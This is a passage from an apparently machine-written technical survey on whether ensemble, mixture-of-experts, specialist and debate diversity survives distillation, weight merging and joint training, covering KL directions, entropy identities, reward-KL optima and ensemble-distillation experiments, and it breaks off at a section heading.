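# Whether internal diversity of reasoning survives distillation, merging and further training

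## What internal diversity is and how models are consolidated

Internal diversity is the presence, within one AI system, of parts or modes that handle inputs in different ways. Examples include a program that averages the predictions of five image classifiers, and a single language model that solves some arithmetic problems in prose and others by writing code. Developers often consolidate such a system, meaning they reduce it to one model. They can do this by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others; by weight merging, which averages or adds the models' parameters; or by jointly training a single model further on everything at once. The resulting model costs less to run and is simpler to deploy, but it may lack some of the differences the developers built the original system for.

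### Systems whose parts differ

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. The common version is the deep ensemble, in which several networks start from different random weights and train on the same data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, treats deep ensembles as the de facto standard for both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. The usual explanation for their performance is that networks with different starting weights settle on different solutions, so their errors only partly overlap.

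The spread of the members' predictions on an input, called the disagreement signal, is useful in itself. If the predictions are similar, the input probably resembles the training data, and if they scatter, it probably does not. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) lists uses for this signal, including choosing which examples are worth labelling and deciding when to ask for human oversight. It also notes that the signal misses any error that all members share, because such an error produces no disagreement.

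A mixture of experts places the differing parts inside one network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or word pieces. In a mixture of experts, some or all of these layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that activates a few of them. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the standard calculation. For a token representation x, the router computes a score for each expert, converts the scores into probabilities g_i(x), and selects the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer then outputs the sum of g_i(x) · E_i(x) over the selected experts, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Most recent models choose experts separately for each token, though *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that a router can also choose once per sequence or document.

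Mixture-of-experts models have a large capacity but need relatively little compute to run, because only some of their parameters are active for each token. The model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active. Despite the name "expert", the routing calculation doesn't assign subjects to experts. Without a training term that balances the load, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts.

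Specialists are whole models, which developers make by copying one checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) several times and training each copy further for a single domain. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used six specialists, covering instruction following, perception, two kinds of business task and two kinds of reasoning. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes one reason for keeping the copies separate, a "see-saw" effect in which training one model for everything means that a gain in one skill brings losses in others.

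A head is an output module on top of a network body that it shares with other heads. Using several heads takes less compute than using separate networks, and developers often provide one per objective or one per ensemble member. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) gave each member of an ensemble its own small head. The heads all read the same internal representation, which limits how far their outputs can differ. How strict that limit is remains an open question in the uncertainty literature.

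In debate systems, several language models, or copies of one model with different roles, answer the same question, criticise one another's answers and revise their own. Using different approaches is meant to expose mistakes that a single chain of reasoning would leave uncorrected. Because running many copies takes a lot of compute, *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distils the debate into one model. *Mixture of Debaters* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which the debating roles are expert modules inside one network.

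Some developers want a system that represents several sets of values. In one such design, Modular Pluralism, a base model works with separate models for different communities, and another model summarises their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which takes Modular Pluralism as its closest predecessor, instead trains one small model to give the range of views directly, because having several models collaborate on every request adds complexity and delay.

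### Three kinds of consolidation

Distillation trains a student to imitate one or more teachers. In the classical form, the developer runs each training input through the teacher and records its probabilities for all possible outputs. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities for the same input closer to the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that these probabilities are useful because they include the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives, which a single correct label omits. When the teacher is an ensemble, the usual target is the average of the members' predictions.

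The gap between student and teacher is normally a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that depends on the order in which they are compared. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher considers likely, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving high probability to outputs the teacher considers unlikely.

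When classical distillation is applied to language models, the student practises only on continuing the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on its own responses. The student generates a response, the teacher scores each token, and training moves the student's probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The updated student then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. When the teachers are specialists, Liang and colleagues and the MiMo-V2-Flash team both send each prompt to one teacher, so mathematics problems go to the mathematics specialist. As a result, the student seldom receives conflicting training signals on the same input, whereas a student of an ensemble always receives a blend of its teachers' predictions.

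Weight merging combines models without further training. The developer averages each parameter across models with the same architecture. In a variant, the developer subtracts the starting checkpoint's weights from each specialist's and adds the differences, usually scaled down, to the checkpoint. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, stress that the models should descend from a shared checkpoint. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the twelfth unit in one independently trained network to match the twelfth in another, and averaging the two mixes unrelated features. Models trained from the same checkpoint keep their units matched.

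In joint further training, the developer pools the examples or rewards for all the domains, styles or objectives and trains a single model on mixed batches from the pool. If the pool includes text that specialist models generated, the method overlaps with distillation. Developers also combine merging with distillation. Liang and colleagues, for example, first merge their specialists and then use the merged model as the student.

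The most obvious reason to consolidate models is to save computation, memory and storage. An ensemble of five networks, a common size, needs five times as much of each as one network, while a merged model needs no more to run than any of its constituents. With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to choose which specialist should answer each request. Developers choose among consolidation methods for other reasons. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes distilling more than ten specialists into one student to avoid the loss of performance that often follows weight merging or reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The DeepSeek-V4 models are mixtures of experts, so a consolidated model can still contain many differing parts.

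### Four things that may survive separately

Knowledge is the facts and skills that any of the original parts held. Specialisation across inputs means the system handles different inputs differently, for example mathematics through one expert and code through another. Variety on one input means the model gives several distinct lines of reasoning or answers when a user asks the same question repeatedly. The disagreement signal is an output from which a user can tell how far the original members differed.

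A model can keep one of these kinds of diversity and lose another. A student might match its mathematics specialist on every test but solve each problem by the same method, where the specialist used three. A mixture of experts might send poetry and code to different experts but give a single fixed answer to any one question. Two findings that seem to conflict can therefore both be correct, such as that a student equals its teachers on benchmarks and that a student has lost its ensemble's disagreement. Neither finding helps much in predicting the other.

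The distinction between variety on one input and specialisation across inputs also matters for values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) separates three aims for a model that serves people with differing values. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all reasonable perspectives, and under distributional pluralism, its responses roughly match the spread of views in a population. Both call for variety on one input. Under steerable pluralism, the context moves the model towards a particular perspective, which is closer to specialisation across inputs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that any claim of pluralism must state its human reference group, such as a whole population, a country or a subgroup. For example, a model could match national opinion closely while misrepresenting every minority in the country.

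### How researchers measure them

Entropy expresses how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on,

H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

in bits. A distribution with everything on one option has entropy 0, and an even split between two options has entropy 1. Researchers compute it over next tokens or over whole answers, and the two can diverge, because many wordings express one meaning. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a remedy, semantic entropy: sample several responses, group those that imply one another, and compute the entropy over the groups.

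For questions with checkable answers the standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer draws that contain no correct answer, and the reported score averages the result over problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

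Pass@1 measures typical accuracy, and pass@k with a large k measures coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve at all. A model can have a higher pass@1 than another but much lower coverage. For example, a model with an even chance of solving each of ten problems has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@10 above 0.99, while a model that always solves six of them and never the other four scores 0.6 on both. Pass@k is only indirect evidence of varied reasoning, because it counts correct answers and a model may reach them all by the same route.

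Studies of specialists rely on the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' average gain over the starting model that the consolidated model keeps. Liang and colleagues define it as

recovery = (S_consolidated − S_start) / (S_specialists − S_start),

where each S is a mean score over all domains and every specialist counts only in its own. A value of 100% means that the consolidated model equals the specialists on average, so a surplus in one domain can offset a shortfall in another. The denominator is often small. In their industrial setting the starting model averages 70.10 and the specialists 73.67, and a single benchmark point therefore amounts to 28 percentage points of recovery. The measure concerns knowledge and skill, and a high value is compatible with any amount of variety on one input.

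Model uncertainty puts a number on the disagreement signal. It is the entropy of the members' mean prediction minus the mean of the members' own entropies:

MU = H(mean prediction) − mean of H(member prediction).

The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and the second is the uncertainty that the members express individually. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from differences between the members. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) calls this same quantity knowledge uncertainty.

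Take two ensembles of two members each, which must decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

| | Member predictions (cat, dog) | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy of members | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Ensemble B | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

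In ensemble B, both members treat the picture as ambiguous, as they might with a badly blurred photograph, and more training data would not help. In ensemble A, each member is nearly certain but they contradict each other, which is typical of an input unlike anything in the training data. Malinin and colleagues conclude that developers should collect new training examples where knowledge uncertainty is high, as in A but not B.

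If each ensemble is distilled into a student that reproduces its mean prediction perfectly, both students output (0.5, 0.5). Each student is as accurate as its ensemble's average, but no calculation on that output can show which ensemble it came from. Repeated sampling doesn't help either, because both students will answer "cat" about half the time, so their answers to the same input vary without showing whether the ensemble's members disagreed.

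Model uncertainty can't be computed for an ordinary student with one output, because it requires the members' separate predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it can also understate disagreement between hesitant members. For example, predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour opposite answers, but their model uncertainty is only 0.03 bits.

Evidence on what survives consolidation comes from mathematical analysis of training objectives, controlled experiments on small or purpose-built models, benchmark tests, measurements inside models, and observation of released models and their training stages.

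## Theory: what the training objectives preserve

A training objective assigns a loss to every possible student, so we can work out before training which students it favours. This depends on how the objective combines several teachers, which direction of KL it uses and, in reward-based training, how strongly it keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Averaging the members' predictions

With the usual target, the average p̄ of the members' predictions p_1, ..., p_M, training adjusts the student's prediction q to minimise

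KL(p̄ ‖ q).

This loss depends on the members only through their average, p̄. It reaches zero when q equals p̄, no matter which members produced that average, which is why ensembles A and B in the cat-and-dog example had identical students.

It might seem that the student would keep more if the developer skipped the averaging and compared it with each member in turn. For a student with one output, this changes only the size of the loss:

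mean of KL(p_m ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + mean of KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

The last term doesn't involve q, so training can't reduce it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that it equals the ensemble's model uncertainty. For ensemble A, the student (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0 against the average and 0.53 bits against the separate members, and no other single output does better. For ensemble B, both losses are 0. A developer could therefore measure the disagreement on each input from the training loss, but the student learns nothing from the term because it contributes nothing to the gradient.

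*Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) proves that the averaged loss never exceeds the member-by-member loss, and argues that the averaged version is easier to train on because it avoids conflicting pressures from the members. This is doubtful for a student with one output. If both versions weight the members equally, the two losses differ by a constant, so their gradients are the same and they lead to the same student.

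Preserving the disagreement between ensemble members requires a student with a separate output for each member. Hydra, a multi-headed student from Tran and colleagues, minimises the mean of KL(p_m ‖ q_m), where p_m is the output of member m and q_m is the output of head m. This loss reaches zero only if every head matches its member, and model uncertainty can then be computed from the heads as it was from the ensemble.

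*Distill What You Trust* (2026) shows that minimising a weighted sum of reverse KLs to several teachers is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a single target, the normalised geometric mean of their predictions. A geometric mean multiplies probabilities, so an option that one teacher gives a very low probability gets little weight, even if another teacher gives it a high one. Suppose one teacher gives three options the probabilities (0.79, 0.01, 0.20) and another gives them (0.01, 0.79, 0.20). Their ordinary average is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), which keeps both teachers' top options in the lead. Their geometric mean is about (0.235, 0.235, 0.53), so the third option now leads, although both teachers gave it only 0.20. *DemoPSD* (2026), which uses a geometric mean of a teacher and its own student, presents this as an advantage, because an ordinary average of teachers with different top options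 gives a diffuse target. The geometric mean may well help accuracy, but it reduces diversity because it gives less weight to options that only some teachers favour.

None of this arises when each prompt goes to a single specialist, because the target is then one teacher's prediction. In that case the objective doesn't discourage specialisation across inputs, though the student's limited capacity might. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) considers the case where the student can reproduce each teacher exactly. The loss on any one domain can then fall to zero, but a single set of weights may not fit all the teachers at once.

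### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL is Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) and reverse KL is Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i), where p denotes the teacher's probabilities and q the student's. Both use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a teacher chooses among four answers with probabilities (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49), as a model might if it used two methods equally often and almost never used any other. Suppose also that training can produce only a student that spreads its probability evenly over the four answers or one that puts nearly all of it on the first.

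| Student | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Single-mode | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Exact copy of the teacher | (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49) | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |

Training with forward KL would select the uniform student, and training with reverse KL would select the single-mode one. The single-mode student does badly on forward KL because it gives the fourth answer only 1% of the time, while the teacher gives it 49% of the time. The uniform student does badly on reverse KL because it puts half its probability on the two middle answers, where the teacher puts only 2%.

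Neither student's diversity matches the teacher's. The single-mode student has lost one of the two methods. The uniform student has kept both, but half of its answers are ones the teacher almost never gives, so its high entropy mostly reflects noise.

Writers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that it drives the student towards the teacher's most likely outputs. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) shows that this is only half of the matter, because reverse KL is the difference of two terms:

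reverse KL = −Σ q_i ln p_i − H(q).

The first term is low when the student gives answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. The second rewards the student for high entropy. In the example, the first term is 0.79 for both the single-mode student and an exact copy of the teacher, because both put 98% of their probability on the teacher's two most likely answers. The first term therefore does not favour using two methods over one, and the exact copy's whole advantage comes from the entropy term.

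*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on distilling video generators, considers a teacher that mixes several non-overlapping components and a student that can represent only one of them. A student that copies component i exactly has a reverse KL of −ln π_i, where π_i is the component's weight in the teacher, so the best student copies the heaviest component. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the losses are 0.67 and 0.71, so a difference of two percentage points determines which component the student loses. Reverse KL adds no separate penalty for the missing component. Forward KL would be infinite for either student, because each gives zero probability to outputs that the teacher produces.

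The proposition depends on the restriction to one component. A student that can match the teacher exactly reaches zero on both measures, so the direction of the KL makes no difference to the optimum. The direction also makes little difference when the student starts very close to the teacher, because the two gradients agree to first order there. However, the ratio of the two models' probabilities must then be near 1 on every token, including rare ones, and a small average KL doesn't ensure that. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the equivalence assumes enough capacity and exact optimisation, which rarely hold for language models with large vocabularies and students much smaller than their teachers.

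### How the divergence changes entropy

The four-answer example shows forward KL selecting a student with more entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL selecting one with less. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, asked how general this is. For forward KL they proved an exact result:

H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student),

where each term is an average over the contexts in the training data. The student ends up with more entropy than the teacher, and the excess is exactly the divergence that training failed to remove.

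The proof relies on multiplying all the student's logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities, by a number slightly above 1, which makes the student more confident. At an optimum, such a small change can't improve the loss, so the average logit must be the same whether the tokens come from the student or from the teacher. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant, so the student's average log-probability must also be the same on its own tokens as on the teacher's. The student's entropy therefore equals its cross-entropy with the teacher, which is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. The uniform student satisfies this identity, since 0.79 + 0.60 = 1.39, but the single-mode student doesn't, so forward KL training would not stop at the single-mode student.

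The result holds whenever the student has a softmax output layer whose scale can change and is at a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The student need not be close to the teacher. The result holds on average over contexts, so entropy may still fall in some of them. It holds in every context only if the student can also adjust its confidence in each one separately.

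Ordinary pretraining is a special case in which the "teacher" is the distribution of human text. The identity then implies that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models with public training data, OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). The two quantities matched closely on the data each model had last trained on, even though developers usually stop pretraining before full convergence. After supervised finetuning, they no longer matched on the original pretraining data. Entropy also fell during finetuning, although finetuning uses forward KL, because the finetuning data has low entropy. Forward KL inflates a student's entropy relative to its teacher's, but the student can still become less varied than it was before if the teacher's entropy is low.

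Reverse KL has no such guarantee. The corresponding equation is

H(student) = H(teacher) + Δ − KL(student ‖ teacher),

where Δ is the extra surprise, measured by the teacher's probabilities, of the student's outputs compared with the teacher's own. Entropy falls if Δ is smaller than the remaining divergence, and rises if it is larger. For the single-mode student, Δ is 0 and the sum is 0.79 − 0.62 = 0.17.

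To see which case is typical, Zucchet and Linderman simulated a very small language model with one linear layer that maps a fixed 128-number vector for each context to probabilities over 64 tokens. They made the task harder by adding contexts or by making the teacher's predictions more diffuse. Students trained with reverse KL ended with less entropy than the teacher over a wide range of settings, but beyond a certain difficulty their entropy jumped above the teacher's. When the teacher is diffuse, nearly all tokens are acceptable, so the teacher-fitting term is almost flat and the entropy term dominates. They also proved that forward and reverse KL become the same objective in the limit of a very diffuse teacher.

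They also tried mixtures of the two divergences. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the weight moved towards reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain weight. As a shortcut, developers often compute the divergence over only the k most likely tokens. Entropy also shifted depending on whether the student or the teacher chose those tokens and on what happened to the remaining probability.

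These results matter for consolidation because on-policy distillation, the usual method for combining specialists, normally uses reverse KL. The two are paired because reverse KL between distributions over whole responses is an average over the student's responses, so it is naturally estimated from those responses, while forward KL is estimated from the teacher's. If the objective compares the models token by token, a developer can use either divergence with text from either model. A loss of variety after on-policy distillation could therefore come from reverse KL, from training on the student's own responses, or both.

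Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from that of the training text in twelve runs. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open language model, and the teachers were instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each teacher, they trained the student on mathematics problems using every combination of forward or reverse KL and the student's own responses or the teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher and both sources of text. On-policy sampling gave slightly *higher* entropy than training on the teacher's text, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. Teacher size barely mattered, perhaps because all three teachers were themselves distilled from the same larger models.

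The direction of the effect is consistent enough to be convincing, but the grid is small, with one run per setting and only one student model and one subject. Training at low numerical precision also froze some parameters that control the scale of the logits, so the grid can't test the exact identity, whose proof relies on that scale. The measure was entropy per token, which can change even if the number of methods a model uses to solve a problem stays the same. Accuracy differed little in a final test at a lower sampling temperature. All twelve distilled students solved between 43.00% and 46.27% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 42.87% before distillation. A developer who looked only at those scores could easily miss the difference in entropy.

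### Maximising a reward

Joint further training often uses a reward r(y) for each response y instead of a teacher. To stop the model π from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference model π_ref, usually the checkpoint at which training starts:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has a known form,

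π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at π = π*.

Under this formula, the same small difference in reward can shift the balance between styles mildly or make one style almost universal, depending on β. Suppose the reference model answers in two styles equally often, and every response in the first style earns 1.0 and every response in the second 0.9. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by exp(0.1/0.1), about 2.7, and the split becomes 73:27. With β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the first style makes up 99.995% of responses.

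If the rewards are equal, the ratio doesn't change at any β. Under the common scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, wrong answers become rarer at the exact optimum, but the correct methods keep the proportions they had in the reference model. A model that starts with a 90:10 split between two correct styles therefore keeps that split, and bringing it to 50:50 with β = 0.1 would take a reward advantage of about 0.22 for the rarer style.

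Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective preserves variety. If one style earns 1.0 and another 0.9, always using the first gives the highest average reward. If both earn 1.0, every split between them gives the same average reward, including 100:0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward objective creates the pressure towards collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the split would be about 53:47.

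A small β can also lead to collapse when all correct answers get the same reward. Because the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), maximising it means minimising a reverse KL to the ideal model π*. A network that can't represent that model has the same problem as the student in the four-answer example. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case. Suppose that training can reach two models, a broad one that is right 95% of the time and lies 0.5 nats from the reference, and a narrow one that is right 99% of the time and lies 3 nats away. With β = 0.1, the broad model scores 0.90 and the narrow one 0.69. With β = 0.01, the narrow model scores higher, at 0.96 against 0.945. As β shrinks, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of variety. The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction, and how small β must be for it to take effect depends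 on which models a given network can represent.

### From the optimum to the trained model

Most of these results describe the best model under an objective, which training may not find. On-policy distillation poses a particular problem because every change to the student also changes the text it trains on. As Zucchet and Linderman explain, standard implementations ignore this effect because estimating it takes a lot of compute and is noisy. These implementations account for each token's immediate loss but not its effect on the rest of the response. The resulting updates don't, in general, follow the gradient of any well-defined objective, so results about an optimum apply to them only loosely.

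The objectives also depend only on outputs. Two students with the same output probabilities have the same loss, even if one uses separate internal parts for mathematics and code and the other uses the same parts for both. The loss on the training prompts does not determine how the student behaves on other prompts. Experiments and internal measurements are therefore needed to find out whether specialisation inside a network survives and whether a student imitates its teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

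### How one student can acquire the features of several members

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses the training process step by step to explain why an ensemble of networks that differ only in their random starting weights is more accurate than any of its members, and why a student the size of one member can inherit much of the gain.

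Their explanation is that a class can be recognised in several ways, which they call views. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is usually enough to identify it. Their simplified example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of images, and only one appears in the other 20%. A network trained on ordinary labels quickly learns one feature per class, and its starting weights determine which one. These features classify 90% of the training images correctly, after which those images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The network then memorises the remaining 10% without learning the other feature of each class. It scores 100% on the training images and about 90% on new ones.

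Another network may learn the other feature. An ensemble of enough networks covers all the features and classifies nearly everything correctly. Distillation passes the features on because images contain faint traces of features from the wrong class, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. The ensemble might give the correct class a score of 2 and the wrong class 0.1, while a network that hasn't learned the wrong class's feature gives 2 and 0. A student that already classifies the image correctly must still learn that feature to reproduce the 0.1.

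Let μ be the share of images in which only one feature of the correct class is strongly present. The theorems show that, with high probability, a single network has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ on new images, while the ensemble and its student both have at most 0.001μ. The student therefore acquires knowledge that no individual member had in full. But it learns by matching the ensemble's combined output, which doesn't show which member supplied which feature, so the disagreement between members is lost.

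The proof makes strong assumptions. The number of classes is very large, each class has two features, and all the features are orthogonal in the input space. The networks have two layers and the same architecture, and distillation uses a truncated version of the usual loss. The structure of the data seems to matter most. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on synthetic inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, without multiple views, ensembles brought no clear gain.

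On real images, the student acquired only part of the ensemble's advantage over a single network. Ten networks of each of several designs were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For ResNet-34, a common image classifier, a single network averaged 71.66% accuracy, the ensemble scored 76.85% and the student 73.74%, so the student acquired 40% of the ensemble's gain. For the much wider ResNet-28-10, the figures were 81.51%, 84.69% and 83.81%, so the student acquired 72% of the gain.

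They also distilled the ensemble into ten separate students and combined those. If the students had all learned nearly the same features, combining them should add little accuracy. For ResNet-28-10, combining the original networks raised accuracy 3.2 points above their average, and combining the students raised it 1.1 points above theirs. For ResNet-34, the gains were 5.2 and 2.0 points. The students were individually more accurate than the original networks and more alike.

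In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained students of ensembles with two to nine members. Larger ensembles produced better students, but the ensemble always beat its student. They took this as evidence against the multi-view explanation, which implies that the student should catch up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Allen-Zhu and Li's own results already showed incomplete transfer. A student might acquire many of the features but not all of them, unlike the theorem's idealised student.

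Their other test repeated the distillation for three rounds, with each student having the same design as its teacher. If each student adds its own features to its teacher's, accuracy should keep rising. In one series on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80%, fell to 95.58%, then rose to 95.62%. But when they also altered the training images at random, a standard technique, accuracy in one series rose every round, from 97.15% to 97.44%. Most of these changes are no more than a few tenths of a point, and repeated runs often differed by about 0.1, so the test can't distinguish well between the explanations.

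Pham and colleagues proposed instead that distillation leads to flatter minima, meaning solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Their CIFAR-10 measurements fit this, since the solution was flatter after the first round, though there was no steady trend afterwards. Their results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, do not fit, because the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but its solution was slightly sharper by both of their measures. Even if the proposal were correct, flatness would explain why a student generalises well but not how it acquires particular features from an ensemble. Both papers tested their explanations on image classifiers, not on models that write out their reasoning.

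## Experiments on ensembles distilled into one network

Researchers who train an ensemble themselves can record each member's prediction on every test input, then measure how much of the members' disagreement the student reproduces. Most experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2022 and established the problem and the main methods, using image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Since 2025, other researchers have re-examined the results and begun to work with language models.

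### Predicting a distribution over predictions

Earlier methods distilled only the ensemble's average. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues proposed a student that still has a single output layer but predicts a distribution over predictions, a Dirichlet with one positive parameter per class. Dividing each parameter by their sum gives the student's average prediction, and a larger sum means the possible predictions cluster more tightly around that average. Training adjusts the parameters to make the ensemble members' predictions as likely as possible.

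Such a student can distinguish the two ensembles in the cat-and-dog example, even though the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. If it outputs (1, 1), every split between cat and dog is equally likely, and the model uncertainty is 0.28 bits. If it outputs (50, 50), nearly all the predictions are close to an even split, and the model uncertainty is 0.007 bits.

In the first test, 100 small networks classified points on three noisy spirals. The individual networks had an average error rate of 13.21%, compared with 12.37% for the ensemble and 12.47% for the student. The student's uncertainty resembled the ensemble's near the training points, but further away its model uncertainty was low in patches where it should have been high. Malinin and colleagues corrected this by adding a ring of distant points and the members' predictions for them to the distillation data.

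They then distilled ensembles of 100 image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a single network had an error rate of 30.4% and the ensemble 26.3%. A student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction had an error rate of 28.0%, about the same as the 27.9% of a student trained to output a Dirichlet distribution over the members' predictions.

The two students differed much more at recognising when a picture was unfamiliar. The table gives the chance that a random photograph from LSUN, a collection of scenes, received a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-100 test image. Guessing would give 50%.

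| System | Uncertainty score used | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Entropy | 75.6% |
| Ensemble | Entropy of the mean | 82.4% |
| Ensemble | Model uncertainty | 88.4% |
| Student of the average | Entropy | 73.8% |
| Dirichlet student | Model uncertainty | 83.8% |
| Dirichlet student, extra images | Model uncertainty | 86.5% |

The ordinary student, trained on the ensemble's average, was more accurate than a single network but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The extra CIFAR-10 images used in the last row also raised this student's score, to 80.6%, so the Dirichlet output doesn't fully explain the best result.

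The Dirichlet student ranked inputs well but got the amount of uncertainty wrong. On unfamiliar images, a student trained on CIFAR-10 consistently gave higher uncertainty than its ensemble. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, shapes that a Dirichlet can't reproduce. They think forward KL then makes the student cover too wide an area. A developer who sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore need a new threshold for the student.

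### One head per member

Each head of Hydra, the multi-headed student from Tran and colleagues, imitates one ensemble member, so the method doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution of the members' predictions. They first trained a single head to match the ensemble's average prediction. They then copied this head once for every other member and trained each head to match its own member. Without this procedure, training sometimes failed to converge.

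The CIFAR-10 ensemble had 50 members. In Hydra, the heads shared most of the network, but each had its own copy of the last block of layers.

| System | Accuracy | Mean model uncertainty | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 92.26% | 0.1055 | 13.7 million |
| Student of the average | 89.33% | not available | 0.27 million |
| Dirichlet student | 87.31% | 0.0280 | 0.27 million |
| Hydra | 89.92% | 0.0074 | 4.0 million |

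Hydra was the most accurate student, but its heads almost always agreed. Its mean model uncertainty was 7% of the ensemble's, compared with 27% for the Dirichlet student. This is a poor result for a method designed to preserve disagreement, especially as Hydra had 14 times as many parameters as the other students.

Tran and colleagues also compared model uncertainty image by image. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, Hydra differed from the ensemble by 0.098 on average and the Dirichlet student by 0.088. A student that reported no disagreement on any image would have differed by 0.1055, the ensemble's mean model uncertainty, so Hydra did barely better. The Dirichlet student was also closer to the ensemble on two sets of altered CIFAR-10 images. When the images were shifted sideways with wraparound, for example, it differed by 0.133 and Hydra by 0.165. Hydra was closer on photographs of house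 numbers, differing by 0.361 against the Dirichlet student's 0.392. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation across three runs, so they don't establish which method is better.

The paper argues that Hydra more faithfully imitated the two entropies whose difference measures model uncertainty, and that the Dirichlet student came closer on the difference itself only because all its uncertainties were inflated. Larger heads also improved Hydra's match. Even so, Hydra's heads did not differ as the ensemble members did, although the training objective reaches zero only when every head matches its member. The copying step may have contributed, since the heads begin identical and still agree wherever training fails to teach them to differ.

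### Little disagreement on the training images

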